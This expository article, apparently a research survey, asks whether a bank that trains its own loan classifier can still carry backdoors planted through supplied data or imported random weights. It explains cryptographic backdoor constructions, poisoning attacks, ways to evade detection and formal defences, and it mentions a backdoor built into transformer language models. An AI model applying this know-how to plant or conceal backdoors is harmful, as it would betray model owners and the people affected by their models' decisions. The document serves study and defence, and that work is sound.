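# Hidden perturbations in training data: can a party that trains its own model still end up with weaknesses only an adversary can find?

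## An adversary who can alter the training data but not the training

Data poisoning is the practice of altering or adding training data to change the model that someone else trains on it. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Some early attacks aimed to wreck a model outright, which an owner who watches the accuracy figures usually notices. A hidden perturbation is a change to a training input that alters what the model learns but that people and routine checks miss. The organisation that trains the model can be honest, choose the algorithm, run the training on its own machines and get good test results. Researchers are still working out whether such a model can carry a weakness that the person who altered the data can exploit and the organisation cannot find.

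*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm builds in a secret way to get any application approved. Suppose instead that the bank trains the classifier itself, on records of past loans that it bought from a supplier. The supplier has altered some of the records, say 1,000 out of 100,000, but has no access to the bank's computers.

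### How a model learns, and how a finished model fails

Each record has an input and a label. The input, $x$, is a row of facts about a loan: income, age, address, amount requested. The label, $y$, gives the outcome, repaid or defaulted. The classifier is a function $F(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A loss function $L$ scores each prediction against its label, and the score is high when the classifier is confident and wrong. Training starts from random weights, takes a small batch of records, works out which slight shift of the weights would lower the loss on that batch (the gradient gives the direction), makes the shift and moves on to the next batch. After enough rounds the weights come close to solving

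$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

for the $N$ records in the set. The starting weights and the order of the batches come from a random number generator, and one number, the seed, fixes everything the generator produces. The bank then measures accuracy on records that it kept out of training. If those came from the same supplier, the test is only as honest as the supplier is.

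The same calculation can be applied to the input, with the weights held fixed, to find which slight change to $x$ would raise the loss. This is the usual way to find an adversarial example, an input changed slightly at the time of use so that a finished model gets it wrong. On a photograph the change can be too faint to see. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed, which for images often means the greatest change to any one pixel. For tables, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that researchers have no agreed measure of an imperceptible change to a row of figures. For a loan application, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest changing the last few bits of the amount requested, which would be very hard to notice.

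The best-known defence is to train on such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L\big(F(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each record, adversarial training finds the change $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, chosen from a set $S$ of allowed changes, such as all those of size at most $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over the distribution $D$ from which the records come. In 2017, a network trained this way reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. By 2025, NIST still counted the method among only three classes of defence that had held up, though it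 requires a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The name of this defence, adversarial training, is unfortunate because it suggests training that an adversary has influenced, when it means something the bank does for its own protection. The bank can carry out every step of adversarial training correctly on records the supplier has altered. The maximum in the formula is taken over changes to inputs around those records, while the records themselves and their labels are used as supplied.

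### Three places to attack

Someone who wants a bad loan approved can attack the bank's classifier in three ways. An input adversary edits an application and submits it to the finished classifier. A data adversary, such as the data supplier, edits records before the bank trains on them. A model adversary edits the weights, the training code or the random numbers used in training. NIST classifies these attacks as evasion, data poisoning and model poisoning, and lists control of the source code, including the random number generator, as a separate capability.

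| | Input adversary | Data adversary | Model adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | An application to the finished classifier | Records that the bank will train on | Weights, training code or random numbers |
| When | At the time of use | Before training | During or after training |
| What the adversary needs to know | The weights, for the strongest attacks; otherwise answers to queries, or a substitute model | Something about the data and the likely kind of model; not the seed | The inner workings of whatever part the adversary changes |
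| What stays behind | Nothing in the model | Altered records in the bank's files, and whatever the model learned from them | A changed model, with no altered record to match |

An input adversary mostly exploits flaws that honest training left by accident, and anyone with the same access can look for them. The other two adversaries can try to plant a flaw of their own, usually a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears when an input satisfies a condition the adversary chose, called the trigger. The classifier works normally on every other input, so the backdoor is a latent weakness that ordinary test results don't reveal.

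To exploit a backdoor, the supplier must alter the training records, and somebody must also put the trigger into a later application. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the culprit gets the trigger into applications by selling a "profile-cleaning" service to would-be borrowers. *MetaPoison* (2020) stresses that targeted poisoning requires no control over the model's input at the time of use. The supplier picks one future applicant and prepares the records so that this applicant's honest, unaltered application is approved. To do this, the supplier must know the application in advance.

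The model adversary has far more freedom, and the next section shows what that freedom makes possible. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists the routes by which information about a trigger rule can reach a model: the labels of poisoned examples, training inputs optimised against the rule, the randomness of training, the weights directly, a secret supplied at the time of use, or an outside service the model consults. The data supplier can use the labels and the inputs. In clean-label poisoning, where every altered record must carry a label that still looks correct, the supplier has little besides the inputs.

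A supplier who can alter only the training data can plant a backdoor with little knowledge of the model or of the rest of the data. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tuned a trigger on one kind of neural network, then trained XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, on the poisoned table. With 1% of the rows altered in a bank-marketing dataset, the trigger worked on about 94% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 85%. The attacker had the whole training table and relabelled the altered rows, so the experiment mainly tests what happens when the attacker doesn't know the model. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker's knowledge of the data instead. They proved that adding a single record can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear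 classifier when the adversary knows only summary facts, such as the number of records, a bound on their size, and the learning algorithm and its settings. They did not study whether anyone would notice the record.

### The data adversary's problem

The supplier wants a particular flaw in a model that does not exist yet and that somebody else will train. That makes the problem a two-level one, with the bank's training nested inside the supplier's planning. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, state it like this:

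$$\min_{\Delta\in C}\ \sum_{j=1}^{T} L\big(F(x^{t}_{j},\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}_{j}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

On the right-hand side, the bank finds weights that fit the records it has, which are $x_i+\Delta_i$ instead of $x_i$. On the left-hand side, the supplier chooses the alterations $\Delta$ so that these weights give the answer $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ ("approve") on the target inputs $x^{t}$. For a backdoor, the targets are ordinary applications with the trigger added. The set $C$ limits the supplier to changing at most $P$ of the $N$ records, each by no more than $\varepsilon$. The labels $y_i$ have no alteration term because they stay unchanged in this version.

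An attacker can to some extent trade the number of records changed against the size of each change. They may change a few records a lot or, as the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) describes, control a much larger share of the training set and change each record only slightly, so that every label remains correct.

The formula omits the requirement that the flaw leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, since the bank will throw the classifier away if it tests badly. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) includes this requirement as the second of two conditions. Training on the altered set must make the model respond to the trigger, and performance on clean inputs must be about the same as it would have been without the alterations. The paper calls the second condition imperceptibility, which can be confusing because it concerns the model's test results, not whether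 a person could see the change in the data.

In the min-max formula for adversarial training, the adversary responds to weights the defender has already settled on, whereas a data supplier has to act before seeing the weights, the seed or the order of the batches. The supplier also can't solve the problem exactly, because that would mean tracing how each alteration affects the entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network, so attackers approximate. *MetaPoison* made the approximation practical enough to poison networks that the victim trains from scratch. Geiping and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. They took an already trained model, computed the shift in its weights that would push the target towards the wrong answer, and searched for small alterations to correctly labelled images that would make the images' own gradients point the same way. When the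 victim later trains on those images, each step that fits them also moves the model towards the attacker's goal. Altering 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by no more than 8 steps of pixel brightness was enough to make a newly trained network misclassify a chosen picture.

There is less evidence for loan records than for photographs. Pleiter and colleagues included a real loan dataset among their tests. In one set of runs, they changed labels and used a rare combination of three common values as the trigger. It worked close to 100% of the time on most combinations of model and dataset with up to 3% of records altered, and accuracy on clean records barely changed. On the loan data, a clean model was right only about 67% of the time, so a few odd approvals could pass as ordinary mistakes. In other runs they left the labels correct, but the attack needed roughly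 twice as many altered loan records, and its trigger was a single value outside the normal range, which a routine outlier check would catch. So neither perturbation was fully hidden. A supplier's attack can also fail if the bank drops the column containing the altered values before training, as *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) observes in a study of insurance data.

### What the bank has that a downloader lacks

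Someone who downloads a finished model gets a file of weights. The bank has a good deal more.

The bank has the whole dataset, including the thousand altered records. It can therefore use some of the better-performing detection methods, which compare how a model represents its training records internally and flag the ones that stand out. Pleiter and colleagues note that a customer of outsourced training can hardly use such methods, because a dishonest trainer will not hand over the poisoned records. But the bank has no clean copy to compare with, and nothing marks the altered rows. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is a deep difficulty, since without assumptions about the data a planted trigger looks like any other regularity. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, and adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to classify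 them as cats. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger on ImageNet even when nobody has tampered with the data. The insurance study suggests that altering the data of a single branch could be enough for a backdoor, and the bank might take the altered records as a sign that the branch has unusually reliable customers.

The bank also chooses the seed. This prevents a family of attacks, including one by Goldwasser and colleagues in which a dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The supplier can still alter the data, but the alterations must work whatever the seed is.

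The bank can also retrain the model, but doing so on the full set with a new seed gains little, because a competent supplier will have planned for it. Retraining on parts of the set is more informative. Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and relabelled those images. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the altered dataset, and measured how the effect of the square grew with the number of marked images in the half. A bank could in principle measure the effect of groups of loan records in the same way, since a loan classifier is small enough to retrain many times. The developer of a large language model can also retrain it, but could not afford to do so 100,000 times.

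### What "only the adversary can find" can mean

If the supplier's backdoor works, whether only the supplier can find it depends on what "find" means. The bank might want to learn whether its classifier has been tampered with, produce an application that sets off the backdoor, or work out the trigger rule. Kaneko treats these as separate tasks, and also separates them from removing the behaviour, which may be possible without doing any of them. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) further distinguishes detecting whether a model has a backdoor from detecting whether the application being processed is a trigger, and a bank could manage one but not the other.

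Four terms keep the possibilities apart. "Efficient" in them means feasible with a realistic amount of computing.

- A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one.
- It is unelicitable if, without the secret, no efficient search finds an input that sets it off.
- It is non-replicable if seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones.
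- It is reconstructible if the rule that decides what counts as a trigger can be learned from labelled examples of it. This one favours the bank.

Each depends on what the searcher can see. White-box access means being able to read all of a model's weights, and black-box access means only being able to query it. NIST uses these terms for the attacker's access, while Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the access of the person looking for the backdoor. The bank has white-box access to its own classifier.

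Two constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor can have some of these properties and lack others, although both need a dishonest trainer. In one, the trainer adds a routine to the classifier that reads part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If the signature is valid, the routine takes over the decision. A bank that reads the model closely may well find this routine, since it is not hidden, so the backdoor is not undetectable to someone with white-box access. It is still unelicitable, because forging even one signature is infeasible, and it is non-replicable, because having many fraudulent applications does not help anyone sign a new one. A bank that found the backdoor would be unable to trigger it, but could protect itself by running the signature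 check on incoming applications and refusing any that pass.

The other construction reverses this. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights. But the trigger is the same adjustment for every application. An employee who sees one application before and after its "cleaning" can subtract one from the other to find the adjustment, then use it to clean any other application.

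In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the adversary is again the trainer, who plants a backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access and that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can exploit without the trainer's secret. Given any input, the trainer can use the secret to find a very different one for which the network gives almost the same output. In the bank example, this would be a hopeless applicant who scores like a sound one. The backdoor is close to an exclusive weakness, which the adversary can exploit easily but nobody else, including the model's owner, can feasibly find.

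The supplier's backdoor is weaker. Suppose its trigger is a combination of three common values. A fraud investigator who compares a few triggered applications will probably see what they share, so the backdoor is replicable. The rule is also simple enough to learn from labelled examples, so it is reconstructible once the bank has obtained such examples. But honest applicants are approved too, so the classifier's output does not distinguish the triggered applications, and the bank may have to wait for the loans to go bad. Until then the backdoor is unnoticed, which is a much weaker property than being undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reviews earlier poisoning attacks and finds none with a formal guarantee against every efficient test; their claims to stealth rely on particular measures or on evading particular defences. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected in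 2022 that poisoning would fall short of white-box undetectability, because statistical methods can detect the traces that poisoned records leave in a trained model.

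## Proofs for an adversary who controls the model or its random numbers

The strongest known backdoors come from cryptography, and all of them need an adversary with access to the model, the training code or the random numbers. They are the standard for judging whether a weakness is exclusive to the adversary, and their proofs show which part of the process the adversary has to control. That part can be as small as the random starting weights. In two of the constructions below, the bank could do all the training itself on clean data and still end up with the backdoor because someone else drew those weights.

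### What the definitions require

Goldwasser and colleagues start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which turns data into a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$, say approve or reject. A backdoor consists of two further algorithms:

$$(\tilde h,\ \mathsf{bk})\leftarrow \mathrm{Backdoor}(\text{data}),\qquad x'=\mathrm{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk})$$

Backdoor also trains a classifier, $\tilde h$, but returns a secret key $\mathsf{bk}$ with it. Activate takes an application $x$ and the key, and returns an application $x'$ that differs from $x$ by at most a fixed amount. The classifier gives $x'$ the opposite answer, so $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$. The adversary doesn't need to know the application in advance.

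To define undetectability, they imagine a test $A$ that receives a classifier made by either Train or Backdoor and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ is the security parameter, roughly the size of the secret, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. The test may have black-box or white-box access to the model, and in the white-box constructions here, the test can also use the training data. Measuring accuracy is a feasible test, so an undetectable backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged.

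The definition is relative to a particular honest training algorithm, so a backdoor can be undetectable compared with one algorithm and obvious compared with another. This matters for some of the later constructions.

Non-replicability compares an outsider who has only the model with one who can also submit applications and get back their triggered versions. It requires that this extra access make the outsider at most negligibly better at producing a new adversarial example. The comparison is necessary because most classifiers have some ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can look for.

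Those ordinary examples also limit how impressive a backdoor is. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard argument. If a classifier reads $n$ independent random bits and is wrong on 1% of inputs, then almost every input is within roughly $\sqrt n$ bit flips of a mistake, which is on the order of 100 flips for 10,000 bits. The cryptographic backdoors need far fewer changes than this when $n$ is large, and they work on every input.

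### A signature check beside the classifier

Before presenting their first construction, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler one that uses a checksum. The adversary splits the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The bit sets whether the number of non-negative entries in that group must be odd or even, and an input passes the checksum if every group meets its requirement. If the bits are chosen at random, any given input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, about one in a million when $n=20$. Someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one entry per group. The adversary adds to the network a small circuit that computes the checksum and, when an input passes, replaces the classifier's answer with the sign of one chosen coordinate.

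This already works as a backdoor, but anyone who reads the network can read the secret bits, and a large enough collection of triggered inputs also gives them away. A digital signature fixes both problems, because checking a signature requires only a public key, while making one requires a private key. The adversary treats each input as three parts $(w,y,\sigma)$, where $w$ is most of the application, $y$ is a single bit and $\sigma$ is a stretch of $n$ bits where a signature could fit:

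$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^{y} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To get an application approved, the adversary sets $y=0$, signs $(w,y)$ with the private key and writes the result into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits.

Black-box undetectability holds because the two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input would require forging a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help with forgery, since they contain only the public key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which most of cryptography already assumes.

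The backdoor is non-replicable because an outsider can learn nothing useful from triggered applications. The outsider could generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new public key into a copy of the model and make as many triggered applications as they liked. They would learn nothing from those applications that they couldn't have learned from the model alone. The real examples could help further only by letting the outsider forge a new signature under the adversary's key, which is infeasible.

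Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the checker harder to spot in the weights. They showed that some lattice-based signature schemes fit into about four layers that look more like ordinary ones, but they couldn't prove that this hides the checker. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest a crude defence: overwriting the coordinates that could hold a signature with random values before the input reaches the model. A bank that knew which coordinates to overwrite could do this easily, provided it didn't need the information being overwritten.

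### Random features with a hidden direction

The other construction is white-box undetectable. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method in which the first layer of the network is random and stays as it is, and training only sets the weights of the last layer. The classifier is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from the normal distribution, one for each input coordinate, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each $b_i$ is a random shift between 0 and 1. Training sets the $w_i$.

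A dishonest trainer follows this recipe except when drawing the $g_i$. The trainer first picks a secret key $s$, then draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer such as $0.5$, $-1.5$ or $2.5$. Adding the key to an input therefore turns every cosine by some whole number of periods plus half a period. Half a period flips the sign of a cosine:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)+\pi(2k+1)\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

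Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, whatever weights $w_i$ the training produced.

A made-up example with two input coordinates and three features shows this. The application is $x=(1,2)$ and the key is $s=(2,2)$, so the triggered application is $(3,4)$. Angles are in turns, where one turn is a full period.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights $g_i$ | (0.5, −0.25) | (−1, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.5) |
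| $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Shift $b_i$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Angle for $x$ | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| Cosine for $x$ | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Angle for $x+s$ | 0.6 | −1.7 | 4.9 |
| Cosine for $x+s$ | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Trained weight $w_i$ | 1 | −1 | 2 |

For the original application the weighted sum is $0.81-0.31-1.62=-1.12$, a rejection. For the triggered one it is $+1.12$, an approval.

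The key here is as large as the application itself only because there are two coordinates. In the theorem, an input with $d$ coordinates can have a key that changes only $d^{1/c}$ of them and has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$, for any whole number $c$. With a million coordinates and $c=3$, the key changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. The lattice problem that protects this key also has only about 100 dimensions, so a smaller key is less secure for the adversary.

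The bank can't see that the $g_i$ are odd because their pattern is visible only along the secret direction. If each $g_i$ is plotted as a point, honest points form a round cloud, while dishonest ones lie in thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Detecting the layers is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the difficulty of this kind of problem. Any test that could tell the finished classifiers apart could also detect the layers, because anyone could build a classifier from the suspicious points by the ordinary method and run the test on it.

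The last layer can come from any method that trains a linear classifier, including methods that certify robustness to adversarial examples, though the proof requires that the classifier's scores not be too close to zero. So a model can look exactly like a certified robust one and still have an adversarial example near every input. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness by inspecting a finished model.

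They sketch the same idea for a one-layer network of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. The secret is a direction along which the random weights vary slightly too much. This version relies on a different assumption, that a problem called sparse PCA is hard, and its guarantee is somewhat weaker. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that a test's possible advantage shrinks towards zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

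The cosine backdoor is easy to copy from one triggered application, and outsiders may not need to copy it. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't establish whether outsiders could do equally well without a key. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that outsiders can do better, using an efficient method that finds stronger adversarial examples than the key supplies. The backdoor is still undetectable to the bank, but it isn't exclusive to the adversary, who gains no power over the classifier that others lack.

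### Backdoors in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own construction to give the key holder an exclusive advantage. They measure its backdoor strength using collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that get nearly the same output. Strength is the smallest output gap an outsider can efficiently reach, divided by the largest gap the key holder ever has to accept. If it is above 1, the key holder can always find a closer collision than any outsider can efficiently find.

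The networks have the form $M(x)=g(Ax)$. The matrix $A$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m$ smaller than $n$. Its entries are drawn at random from the normal distribution and stay fixed during training. Such matrices are commonly used to compress data while roughly preserving distances. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. The remaining layers $g$ can be deep and can train normally, as long as they never stretch or shrink distances too much. This condition ensures that two inputs with nearly the same output were already nearly the same after $A$, where the cryptography applies.

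To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a random list $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s and draws each row of $A$ so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. For instance, the row $(0.7,-1.2,0.4,0.9)$ and the list $z=(1,1,-1,1)$ give $0.7-1.2-0.4+0.9=0$. Then for every input,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

and the network gives $x$ and $x+z$ almost the same output. An outsider who wants a collision has to find a suitable list for a matrix that is already there. With four columns there are 16 lists of signs to try, and with 784 columns there are $2^{784}$. Faster methods exist, but they stop at much larger gaps, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no efficient method can come close if learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, is hard. The strength of the backdoor grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

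Undetectability is statistical here, meaning that even with unlimited computing power, no test can achieve an advantage greater than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A simple test that adds up the squares of all the entries of $A$ reaches that order. The sum is slightly lower for a planted matrix because each row has almost no length in the direction of $z$. The advantage slowly shrinks toward zero as $n/m$ grows.

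The proof therefore establishes little about small networks. In a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes, the first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance at such sizes to later work. The demonstration does show that the restrictions on the network are tolerable, since a simple classifier on top of the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for purely linear models. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 columns, the planted list gave a gap of a few ten-billionths, while the best gap found by three search algorithms was between 0.03 and 0.13.

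The key holder also can't change the model's answers at will, for example by making any bad application they choose score like a good one. They can only add $z$, or a multiple of it, and hope that the change matters to a person but not to the model. In the theorem, each coordinate moves by one step, which nobody would see in a photograph, so the demonstration used a scaled-up $z$ to make the two pictures look different. The pictures had to be greyer to keep the altered pixels within range, and accuracy fell to about 86.5%. Since the change is the same each time, anyone who sees one colliding pair can work out $z$ and use the weakness too.

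| | Signature check | Cosine features | Compressing layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary supplies | Extra circuitry in the model | Random first-layer weights | Random first-layer weights |
| What the key does | Sets the answer | Flips the answer | Finds another input with nearly the same output |
| White-box undetectable | No | Yes | Yes, with an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ |
| Can outsiders match it using the model alone? | No | Yes | No |
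| Does one triggered pair reveal the key? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption | One-way functions | Lattice problems | Lattice problems, for the exclusivity only |

None of the three has every property the adversary would want. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Later work gets closer by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this approach is far from practical and that even the "honest" models in that work must contain scrambled circuits, which no ordinary training run would produce.

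Two 2026 papers try to extend white-box undetectability to the image classifiers that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds a faint, sparse signal to the final, fully connected layers of a trained classifier and hides it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. The proof compares the backdoored classifier with the same classifier plus noise alone. In the second paper, Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce such weights. Their own method strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, and they argue that every trained network has such directions. They conjecture that this change is undetectable, but nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights well enough for a proof.

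Eggen and colleagues describe a backdoor construction for language models by Draguns and colleagues (2024). It writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most such models, so that no efficient search can elicit the backdoor, even with access to the weights. The construction falls short of full white-box undetectability.

### When a defender can win

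All these results concern a defender who has to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. Christiano and colleagues set up the easier task, recognising a triggered input when it arrives, as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
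4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it, or even see it before choosing $f$, could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove the backdoor. The defender could not then tell the original from the altered version.

With unlimited computing, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class. This measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one over the VC dimension. A linear classifier with 20 features has VC dimension 21, so to be safe the attacker would have to change the answers on roughly one application in 21, which a bank might well notice.

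In the proof, the defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspicious function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the label of the input in question. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss all the altered inputs. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspicious function's output.

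This procedure takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that if there is an efficient way to learn the class, there is also an efficient defence. For a single decision tree with uniformly random inputs, the defence is faster than learning. The defender follows the input down the tree and rejects it if it ends at an unusually deep leaf, because a rule that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree. This defence doesn't carry over directly to a bank that uses XGBoost, because XGBoost adds up many trees and the bank's inputs are far from uniform.

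For general programs of feasible size, the defender loses if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. The attacker scrambles a function whose answers look random, then makes a second scrambled version with the answer at $x^*$ reversed. Even with the full program and $x^*$, the defender can't do meaningfully better than guess which version it has. Christiano and colleagues add that the defender would win easily with the secret number used to build the original function. They suggest more generally that access to the training process and data, which the bank has, might make defence feasible when it isn't feasible with the finished model alone.

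A data supplier is a weaker opponent than the attacker in this game, because the attacker picks $f^*$ directly, while the supplier can only get functions that honest training produces. So where the game's other conditions hold, the defences also work against the supplier. The impossibility result doesn't transfer, since nobody expects ordinary training on altered records to produce a scrambled program.

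### What remains open when the bank trains

Training its own classifier protects the bank from a dishonest training firm, but not from whatever it brings in from outside.

The most familiar import is a set of starting weights. Many organisations download a trained network and continue training it on their own data, but this mostly won't remove a backdoor that uses the signature check. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only if changing it slightly would change the loss. The checker outputs the same thing on every input that lacks a valid signature, so in a natural implementation its weights have zero gradient on those inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result, in which they run three copies of a network side by side and take a majority vote. No change to a single weight can then alter the answer, so every gradient is zero and further training leaves the whole network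 unchanged. A bank would probably notice if a network didn't learn anything, but it would be less likely to notice if only the checker stayed frozen while the rest of the network trained normally.

Other backdoors may not survive as well. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* in some configurations but not others. That backdoor and the one by Eggen and colleagues are both in the last layers, so a bank that kept only the earlier layers and trained new final ones would remove either one. It is an open question whether the cosine backdoor would survive if training also adjusted the first layer.

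Imported random numbers are easier to overlook. In both the cosine and the compression constructions, the adversary's work is finished once the first layer exists. The proofs would still apply if the bank took that layer from a supplier but collected its own clean data, trained everything else on its own machines and checked every step. The bank can prevent this attack by drawing the numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues list other remedies for a client who has to rely on someone else: the client can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it sampled properly, or several servers can generate the numbers jointly, which works if at least one of them is honest.

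An adversary who could only recommend a seed for an honest generator would have a much harder task. About one random $g_i$ in 50 falls within 0.01 of a half-integer along a given key, so the adversary would have to try around $50^{300}$ seeds to find one that makes 300 of them do so. An adversary might also control the order of the training data. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues mention that a bad order may be enough to make a model perform badly, but none of these proofs shows that choosing the order can create an undetectable backdoor.

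Even if a bank trains its own model, third-party software can give an adversary control over the weights or the random numbers. A training library that can write to the weights can insert a signature check, and one that supplies the random numbers can draw them from a layered distribution. The model might then show no trace of the attack, but someone could find the code responsible in the library. Cryptographic proofs that a computer carried out the agreed training would catch altered code, but they take considerably more computation than the training itself and would miss the random-number attacks unless they also covered the sampling. If the bank can bound the size of the trigger, adding noise to incoming applications can also disable some backdoors without anyone finding them.

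The data supplier controls neither the model nor its random numbers. In the cosine network, the supplier cannot give the first-layer weights a layered structure by altering the records, because the bank draws those weights without looking at the data. To get a signature check into the model, the supplier would have to provide examples that cause honest training to produce one, and Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on doing that with poisoned labels.

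## Proofs for an adversary who controls only the data

A supplier can plant a rule through examples only if the bank's classifier has the capacity to represent it and can learn it through training. There are theorems about both conditions.

### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies a learner that searches a class of functions for one that fits every training example. The adversary takes inputs with one label, adds a trigger that doesn't change the correct answer, gives them the other label, and puts them in the training set. The attack succeeds if the learned function is accurate on ordinary inputs but wrong on nearly all triggered ones.

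Whether this can work depends on the memorisation capacity of the function class. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which functions in the class can assign any combination of answers while still giving the right answer on the inputs that occur in practice. The adversary can plant a backdoor if and only if some allowed trigger moves ordinary inputs into a set of this kind.

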